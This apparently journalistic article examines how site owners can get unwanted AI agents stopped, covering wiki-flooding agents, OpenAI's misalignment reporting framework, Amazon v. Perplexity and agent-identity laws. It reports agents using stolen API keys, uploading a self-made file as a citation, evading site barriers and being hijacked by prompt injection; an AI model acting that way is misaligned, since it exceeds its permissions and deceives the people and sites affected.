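In both cases people complained by replying to the agent, but operators usually hand a mailbox over to an agent so that they don't have to read it themselves. The guesthouse owner would do better to phone the travel company, or to use an address on its website that the agent has never written from.

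Even if an outsider reaches the operator, the operator may not stop the agent. The person behind the matplotlib agent ran it on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, so they could have switched it off without disturbing anything else. But they kept it running for six days after it attacked Shambaugh.

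### What OpenAI's reporting framework covers

The volunteer might expect more from a large company with a formal procedure. On 16 September 2026, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki incident, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases from the previous six months.

OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour that isn't consistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. But an outsider may want an agent stopped even if its behaviour doesn't meet that definition. If an OpenAI customer had told an agent to rewrite the volunteer's wiki, and the agent had followed that instruction, it might not count as misaligned.

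Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment teams then establish what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company. The employee can also ask OpenAI to make the case public, but technical staff decide whether to do so, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Neither outlet describes a way for outsiders to flag an incident, so the volunteer would have to find an employee and persuade them to do it for her.

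The framework sorts cases into three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require OpenAI to notify third parties | No fixed date |

These are targets for telling the public about an incident, and they don't commit OpenAI to stopping an agent by any date. According to ITPro, the framework is partly meant to let OpenAI publish a report before it has fully solved the problem. OpenAI could therefore meet the six-day target while the agent was still running.

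The volunteer's case might not have a target. *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track for larger investigations, which is meant particularly for complex cases that involve third parties. An agent on somebody else's wiki involves a third party, although a simple case might still qualify for a faster track.

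Outsiders have a stake in these cases because agents used other people's accounts or services in at least three of the first six. One agent searched for exposed API keys and used them without permission. Another worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes and, when the user asked for a source, uploaded its own file to the internet to cite. A group of agents exchanged files through a public hosting site although their task allowed only local files.

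### Other ways into OpenAI

OpenAI's separate plan for responding to safety incidents is closer to what the volunteer needs. Under it, staff investigate the cause and take steps to contain the problem. Automated monitoring, employees and end users can all trigger the plan, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The volunteer is not an end user of the agent on her wiki, but if she has a ChatGPT account, she could send her complaint as feedback, much as OpenAI's own staff first approached Hugging Face as a customer. Whoever sorts the feedback would then have to recognise that she is reporting an incident, not commenting on her own chats.

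OpenAI also has a Safety Bug Bounty, which encourages outside researchers to report risks from autonomous agents, according to *Guide AI Behavior and Report Agentic Vulnerabilities with OpenAI Initiatives* (2026). It may suit someone who can show that an agent got around its restrictions, as the agents on DseWiki did, but it is a poor fit for a complaint about an unwelcome agent that works as designed.

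European rules could put some pressure on OpenAI, which has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the five days begin when the provider becomes aware of the breach. A detailed complaint from a victim could arguably start that period, since the company could no longer claim ignorance. But this deadline, too, is for reporting a breach, not for stopping an agent, and unwanted edits to a page about an old mill are unlikely to count as a serious breach.

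### What happened to 35,832 security warnings

The closest comparison with measured results comes from internet security. Researchers who scan the web often find the same flaw on thousands of sites and have to warn owners who have never heard of them. Like the volunteer, they need a working contact, a reader who believes them, and someone willing to act.

Two teams have tested this on a large scale. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of organisations of security problems in their networks to find out which features of a notice matter most. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable web applications and tracked the results for a month. They also kept a control group of owners who received no warning.

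| Result of Stock and colleagues' experiment | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reports sent | 35,832 |
| Reports successfully received | 2,064 (5.8%) |
| Chance of a repair once the owner had read the report | About 40% |
| Applications still exploitable after a month | 74.5% |

Most of the reports never reached anyone. If 40% of the 2,064 received reports led to a repair, that would be about 830 repairs, or 2.3% of the reports sent. Even if every received report had led to a repair, the share would have been only 5.8%. If half the reports had arrived and 40% of those had led to a repair, the share would have been 20%. Stock and colleagues concluded that no reliable channel for such notices existed.

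About a quarter of the applications were no longer exploitable after a month, which is far more than 2.3%. Most of those repairs were probably routine updates or otherwise unrelated to the warnings, since the notified sites did only marginally better than the control group, though the difference was statistically significant. Similarly, if the edits stop an hour after the volunteer sends her email, the email may not be the cause. The agent may have finished its task, in which case the operator may start it again the next day.

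Later work found no easy remedy. *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, reports another experiment, on more than 24,000 domains, to learn why notices had so little effect. It summarizes earlier studies as showing that notices help a significant fraction of operators but leave the vast majority of systems unrepaired. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contacts for large numbers of parties as a challenge.

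The volunteer's case showed how a warning can fail. *Make notifications great again*, a study of warnings about badly configured name servers, notes that the sender may be unable to identify the right recipient, and that the recipient may distrust, overlook or misunderstand the message. These problems get worse as the number of notices grows. If many site owners begin writing to the same few agent platforms, each complaint will join a longer queue.

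*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a method that relies less on goodwill, which is to quarantine a vulnerable system until its owner repairs it. A platform could likewise suspend a misbehaving agent until its user corrects the instructions, which would give the user a reason to read the complaint.

### Why the comparison may mislead

The volunteer's chance of reaching an operator through a published contact could be much better than 5.8%. That figure comes from a mass mailing ten years ago to the owners of ordinary websites, whereas she is writing one message, about one agent, to a company that may have staff to deal with complaints. The people whom Stock and colleagues tried to reach were more like her than like an agent platform. Reuters also got no replies when it wrote to the owners of small sites that OpenAI's agents had visited.

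Her chance of persuading the reader could be better or worse than 40%. A site owner who reads a security warning has a good reason to act because the flaw endangers his own site, but he may find it hard to fix. An operator can often stop an agent with one command, but loses whatever the agent was doing for him. I expect careless operators to agree readily once they understand what is happening, and operators who profit from the unwanted activity to ignore her.

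A stop request is also more urgent than a message asking an owner to repair his site. A repair after three weeks counted as a success in the experiment, but stopping the agent that late would not help the volunteer.

Some internet researchers do receive stop requests from strangers whose machines they probe. ZMap, a free program that can scan the whole public internet, accepts a file of addresses to skip. When a network's owner objects, the researchers can add its addresses to the file, and every later scan that uses the file will skip that network. A platform could keep a similar blocklist for its agents, but scanning is an easier case. The researchers lose almost nothing by skipping one network among millions, whereas a travel company's agent may have a customer who wants to stay at the guesthouse that objected.

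### What a delay costs the volunteer

The table assumes the agent keeps making 40 edits a minute and the volunteer still needs ten seconds to undo each one. The right-hand column uses the average rate on DseWiki in its busiest week, when agents made about 13,000 edits.

| Time until the agent stops | Edits at 40 a minute | Time to undo them by hand | Edits at DseWiki's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 400 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 13 |
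| 1 hour | 2,400 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 77 |
| 1 day | 57,600 | 160 hours | About 1,860 |
| A weekend (Friday 18:00 to Monday 9:00) | 151,200 | 420 hours | About 4,900 |
| 8 days | 460,800 | 1,280 hours | About 14,900 |

A day's delay would add four 40-hour weeks to her work. OpenAI aims to publish its simplest reports within six business days, which is usually eight days including the weekend. If a company took that long to stop an agent, she would be left with nearly half a million edits.

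An agent is unlikely to keep up 40 edits a minute for that long. At that rate, it would take about seven hours to make the roughly 17,000 posts that, by SiliconANGLE's count, researchers found on DseWiki. Some wiki software lets an administrator undo all of one account's edits at once, which would cut the cleanup to minutes if the agent used one account, but the agents on DseWiki used 3,700 names.

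### When to block first

The volunteer can estimate whether she has time to wait for the operator. Suppose she is willing to spend an hour on repairs, in which she can undo 360 edits, and thinks the operator will need a day to respond. She can then wait only if the agent makes fewer than 360 edits a day, or one every four minutes. The agents on DseWiki were about five times faster than that in their busiest week, and hers is 160 times faster, so she should block it before she writes to anyone.

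The person complaining needs some evidence, but collecting it hardly delays the block. At 40 edits a minute, the agent produces ten examples in 15 seconds.

If she blocks the agent at her web server, the server can still record each attempted request, including the signature if there is one. She can then check whether the attempts continue after she sends her email. If they end at the time the operator gives for stopping the agent, she has good evidence that it stopped. A firewall that drops the connection before the server reads the request would also protect the wiki, but it would leave her with at most a list of IP addresses.

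If the agent looks like an ordinary visitor, the wiki's administrator may have to stop everybody from editing for a day or two. Hardly anyone would notice on a wiki as quiet as DseWiki, though it would be a drastic step on Wikipedia.

Blocking first makes less sense when the agent sends few messages and the block would also cut off people the recipient wants to hear from. The guesthouse owner receives perhaps one unwanted enquiry a day, and if she blocks the travel company's domain, she may also lose messages about guests who have already booked. She has time to telephone the company, give it two days, and set up a filter if the enquiries continue.

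Blocking an agent also helps little when most of the harm happens elsewhere. Shambaugh could not have blocked a post on the agent's own blog, and if Pike had blocked AI Village's address, the agents could still have emailed everyone else. The emails to strangers ended only when the agents' operator decided to stop them.

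## What makes operators identify their agents, and what are the objections?

Signing an agent's requests makes the agent easier to complain about, so operators need an incentive to do it. The main incentive is better access to websites, for instance through Cloudflare's "verified" status.

But a site that can recognise an agent can also refuse it with a single rule. In an invented example, ExampleBot's operator wants it to visit 1,000 sites, 300 of which refuse any AI agent they recognise. If the bot signs its requests, it gets into 700 sites. If it instead poses as a person using Chrome, and one site in ten catches and refuses it, it gets into 900. Signing would get the bot into more sites only if more than 30% of sites caught the disguise.

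Operators have more reason to identify their agents when sites are better at spotting disguised ones. If Zohaib Ahmed is right that traditional tools can hardly detect disguised agents, many operators lose little by hiding theirs. An operator can also identify its agents in some settings but not others. OpenAI may do this with its dots, which sign requests sent from the cloud but probably not those sent from a customer's own computer.

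### Amazon's demand that Comet identify itself

The best-known dispute over an agent's identity concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in Assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for instance in the user agent string, and limit them to the public parts of the site. If Comet had followed both rules, its Assistant could have looked at products but not used anyone's account. The law firm Ropes & Gray writes in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that Perplexity declined to use a user agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

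Amazon complained several times before it sued Perplexity. The table gives Amazon's version of events, taken from its lawyer's letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), and from PPC Land's report on the complaint, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

| Date | Amazon's complaint or action | Perplexity's response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Perplexity is buying goods for its customers through Amazon accounts that it manages | Agrees to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies agree on terms |
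| Early August 2025 | Comet must identify itself | Refuses, and denies that Comet is "agentic" |
| 19 August 2025 | Amazon puts up a technical barrier | Releases a version of Comet that gets around it within 24 hours |
| 12 and 29 September 2025 | Amazon tells Perplexity's chief executive that Comet's activities are unauthorised | Continues |
| 31 October 2025 | Kaba demands that Comet identify itself, with an answer by 3 November | Publishes a blog post accusing Amazon of bullying |

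Amazon knew which company made Comet, so it could write to the chief executive by name without needing a signature to identify the operator. Amazon says its first complaint worked but later ones failed, even though they reached the right people. A volunteer who has an agent's valid signature and a working contact for its operator could get the same refusal.

Amazon wanted a label on each request so that it could apply its rules to the agent and not to the customer. Kaba argued that a store needs this to monitor agents, restrict harmful behaviour and protect customers' data. He cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet through prompt injection. He also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, although that is surely the customer's concern.

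### Perplexity's defence

Perplexity answers that the Assistant is the customer's own tool. "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you," the company wrote in *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), because it visits a site with the customer's credentials, permissions and rights. The post distinguishes such "user agents" from crawlers and scrapers, and describes an assistant that works only at the user's request and solely on the user's behalf, as reproduced in Sneos' *Intelligent reply to Perplexity cofounder blog* (2025).

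Perplexity also says that Amazon objects to AI agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon is hardly neutral, since it is building similar shopping tools of its own, as Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025) notes.

I find the defence fairly strong where the customer has logged in. If the Assistant misbehaves, Amazon can see whose account it is using and warn the customer or suspend the account. The defence is weaker for a wiki that accepts anonymous edits, because the volunteer has no customer to write to.

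The defence also assumes that the agent does what the customer wants. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection still uses the customer's credentials but follows the attacker's instructions. A site that can't tell the agent from the customer will find the hijacking harder to detect.

### What the courts have decided

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She thought Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

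The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, overturned her order on 4 August. The law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the judges held that it was the customer who accessed Amazon. They relied on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, according to a passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, said the conclusion was right because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

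The ruling is narrow. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court did not address whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, because it had already decided the question of access. It also ruled only on a temporary order, not on the whole case.

Under the ruling, the customer is the one accessing Amazon, so Perplexity could tell someone who wants the agent stopped that the customer is legally responsible. But the Assistant can't navigate without instructions from Perplexity's servers, so Perplexity could stop it on every customer's computer at once.

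Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That could bring the courts closer to the question of identification, because Amazon's terms require agents to be identified.

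In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a federal judge cut parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon had sued almost 13 months earlier. None of these rulings establishes a general duty for agents to identify themselves, and a wiki owner could hardly afford a lawsuit that long.

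### Amazon and the banks shut agents out

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can browse, fill in forms and shop. Amazon blocked it twelve days later. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's terms. Constantin reports that Amazon told Bloomberg it had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and that Meta had declined.

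Amazon made much the same complaints as before: that Meta had not told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that Muse appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords, because they are kept in secure storage and used from there. Meta didn't say why Muse doesn't identify itself.

A site as large as Amazon can evidently recognise some agents that don't identify themselves, which weakens the case for hiding an agent's identity, at least on large sites. Amazon also says that its own agent for shopping on other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Such an opt-out is close to a permanent stop request. If Meta offered one, the guesthouse owner could use it without having to detect Meta's agent.

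The banks followed in October. The table draws on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* and covers outside agents that log in with a customer's own credentials.

| Bank | Position on outside agents | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Does not permit them | Agents can read data such as balances through a connector such as Plaid |
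| Citigroup | Does not permit them | Limited reading through certain connectors |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is developing connections that let agents read information but not move money |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block, but reserves the right to end access | Customers can use agents at their own risk under terms effective from 24 November |

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that admitting any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokeswoman confirmed to CNBC that the bank does not let third parties log in with customers' credentials, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. On 22 October, two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that major banks were blocking agents. Morgan Stanley was among them, although it had seen no rogue agents on its systems, according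 to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot these agents, but IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says that banks may struggle to tell an agent from the account holder when the agent uses the customer's password. Both may be true, because banks can't count the agents they miss.

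An operator that cooperates by using a connector can get the data the customer has allowed it to read, and the bank knows which connector is requesting it. But identifying an agent doesn't give it full access. JPMorgan has set no date for letting even approved agents act in an account, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. So an operator whose product is meant to pay bills still has a reason to use the customer's password and hope the bank doesn't notice.

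The banks also have money at stake. An agent could move a customer's savings from an account paying about 0.1% to one paying between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. One estimate in the National Law Review puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. The security risk is real, but banks would have a reason to keep these agents out even if they posed no such risk.

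### What the law requires

A law can require an operator to disclose that its agent is an AI, give its own name, provide a contact, or act on stop requests. Lawmakers have focused on the first of these, which is the least useful to someone who already knows they are dealing with an agent.

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Since 2 August 2026, whoever develops such a system and puts it on the market must design it so that people know by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

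This rule seems to cover an agent that emails the guesthouse owner, but it may not cover one that edits the volunteer's wiki, because editing a page isn't talking to anybody. In either case the duty falls on the developer, who may not be the operator or be able to stop the agent. The agent can also comply fully by writing "I am an AI assistant" at the top of every unwanted message.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, is narrower. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about whether it is human in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. An operator avoids liability by clearly disclosing that the bot is a bot. The law would have been little help on the German wiki, where nobody was selling anything, or against the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, which didn't pretend to be human.

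China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, come a little closer to identifying the operator. Besides visible labels, they require a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the name or code of the service that produced it. That service may be only the model provider rather than the agent's operator, though, and text pasted into a wiki has no metadata of its own.

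Two initiatives from early 2026 deal with agent identity directly, but neither is binding. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January, recommends giving each agent an identity that can be traced to a responsible person or department. This helps an organisation keep track of its own agents, which it must do before it can act on a complaint. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on AI agent standards, which covers identity.

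Older laws on email and personal data go further, although they weren't written with AI agents in mind. The US CAN-SPAM Act requires a commercial email to include a postal address and a way to opt out, and the sender must honour an opt-out within ten business days. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company that uses someone's personal data must tell that person who it is and how to reach it. The person can object to the use, and the company must normally respond within a month.

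| Law | Disclose that it is an AI | Name someone | Offer a contact | Act on a stop request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, in direct interactions | No | No | No |
| California's bot law | To avoid liability for certain deceptions | No | No | No |
| China's labelling rules | On generated content | The AI service, in metadata | No | No |
| CAN-SPAM Act | No | The sender | Yes | Yes, for commercial email |
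| GDPR | No general duty | The company using the data | Yes | It must consider an objection, and must stop direct marketing |

The last two rows have gaps as well. An enquiry about a room is not an advertisement, so CAN-SPAM would probably not cover the travel company's agent. The GDPR doesn't apply to a private person's purely household activities, which may exempt the traveller who runs an agent from his own laptop. The GDPR also gives the volunteer no right to object to edits about an old mill, because it covers only information about people.

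Lawmakers could extend the rule for commercial email to agents. The operator would have to give a working address with each message or edit, and keep its agents away from anyone who objected. The email rule gives senders ten business days to honor an objection, which would be far too long for an agent making 40 edits a minute, but software could add a site to a blocklist in seconds.

### Who decides which agents may use the web

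If every agent has to identify itself, someone will decide which identities to accept. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, describes the Amazon case as a fight for internet users' right "to choose whatever AI they want". Perplexity's lawyer, Chris Michel, told the court that Amazon sued because it wanted customers to use the site in "its preferred way", according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*.

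Browser agents are appealing largely because they don't need permission. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that a browser agent clicks the same links and fills in the same forms as a person, so a site doesn't have to build anything for it. A customer can switch to a new assistant without waiting for each shop and bank to approve it. The events of autumn 2026 suggest that approval could be slow, especially when the site sells a rival product or the agent might cost it money.

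Amazon replies that a business should be able to choose its partners. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison fits an agent that sells a service built on someone else's shop, but it fits a customer's own browser less well, since restaurants aren't expected to approve the phones customers use to order.

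An intermediary such as Cloudflare could have more influence than any single shop, because a large part of the web may refuse an agent that Cloudflare won't verify. But the signing protocol doesn't depend on a central authority, since operators publish their own keys and anybody can keep a registry. The volunteer could use a list from other local history wikis instead of Cloudflare's.

This answers the objection in theory, but most site owners will probably keep their provider's default settings, so whoever chooses the default registry will have most of the power. An operator excluded from one registry can appear in an open one, but site owners don't have to consult it. They would have more choice if their provider let them switch registries as easily as they can switch search engines in a browser.

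None of this is a good reason for an agent to be untraceable. A site could admit every agent that signs and use the signature only to complain to the operator, but operators can't rely on sites to do so.

### Small developers and researchers

A small developer can already sign requests, since the keys are free, the code is public, and a domain costs at most a few dollars a month. It is harder to persuade sites to admit an agent they've never heard of. A site that admits only well-known agents, such as OpenAI's, would block a student's new research crawler even if she signed every request correctly.

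Some researchers have a further problem, because their studies work only if the site treats them as ordinary visitors. Someone testing whether a shop shows different prices to different people can't announce the test in every request, because the shop could then show the researcher's program a different price from the one everyone else sees.

In the Perplexity case, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, raised the related concern that Amazon's reading of computer crime law would chill journalism and research in the public interest (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) on the same side.

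These groups were arguing about hacking law, not signatures, and requiring agents to carry a contact address would be much milder than treating unapproved access as a crime. But the address could still reveal to a site that an agent is testing its prices. A better rule might exempt programs that only read pages at a modest rate and require identification from those that edit, post, buy or send messages. The volunteer's complaint is about edits, so she would lose little from the exemption.

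### Privacy and self-hosted keys

Identification can also expose the person behind an agent. A platform's shared signature would reveal little about the traveller, but if he ran his own agent and published its key on his personal website, every site it visited could recognise him.

The two objections therefore conflict. Self-hosted keys free a small operator from the large platforms, but they also identify that operator. A person who wants privacy is better off using a platform's shared key, but that gives the platform more power over which agents get in.

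Cryptographers have a partial answer in anonymous credentials, which let an agent prove that a trusted organisation vouches for it without revealing who it is. One such system is Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024. One version uses a blind signature, in which an issuer signs a token without seeing it. In an example with small numbers, the issuer's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

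1. The agent picks a random token, 5, and a secret number, 2. It hides the token by computing 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the agent's account is in good standing. It signs by raising 7 to the power of its private key, and 7⁷ leaves 28. It returns 28.
3. The agent divides 28 by its secret number and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on the original token.
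4. The agent shows the site the token, 5, and the signature, 14. The site computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5. This matches the token, so the signature is genuine.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the site has seen only 5 and 14. Even if they compare notes, they can't connect the two pairs, because any token could have produced the 7 with a suitable secret number. (Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the private key from the public one, as anyone could here.)

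### What anonymity costs the person complaining

Anonymous credentials could protect the volunteer's wiki quite well. Suppose she requires a new token for every edit, and the issuer gives each account 20 tokens a day. An agent making 40 edits a minute would run out after 30 seconds. She wouldn't have to identify anyone or wait for a reply.

But she couldn't get the agent stopped. If she sent the 20 tokens to the issuer, it could confirm that it had signed them, but the system is designed so that the issuer can't tell for whom. Even if it wanted to help, it couldn't warn the operator, suspend the account or check whether the same agent was rewriting other wikis.

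The limit would not help the guesthouse owner, who gets one unwanted enquiry a day. A limit low enough to block that agent would also block every traveller's first enquiry. She needs someone to tell this particular agent to stop contacting her, which is impossible if the system hides which agent is which.

A group signature is a compromise. Any member of a group can sign for the group, and a site can't tell which member signed, but an appointed party can open the signature and find out. The volunteer would send the signature to that party, which could then forward her complaint to the operator without telling her who the operator is. But a government could also order that party to identify a dissident's agent, so users have to trust it to resist or to demand good evidence.

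A platform can offer much the same compromise without new cryptography by giving its agent a different label at each site. The traveller stays anonymous to the guesthouse owner, though not to the platform, which already has his account.
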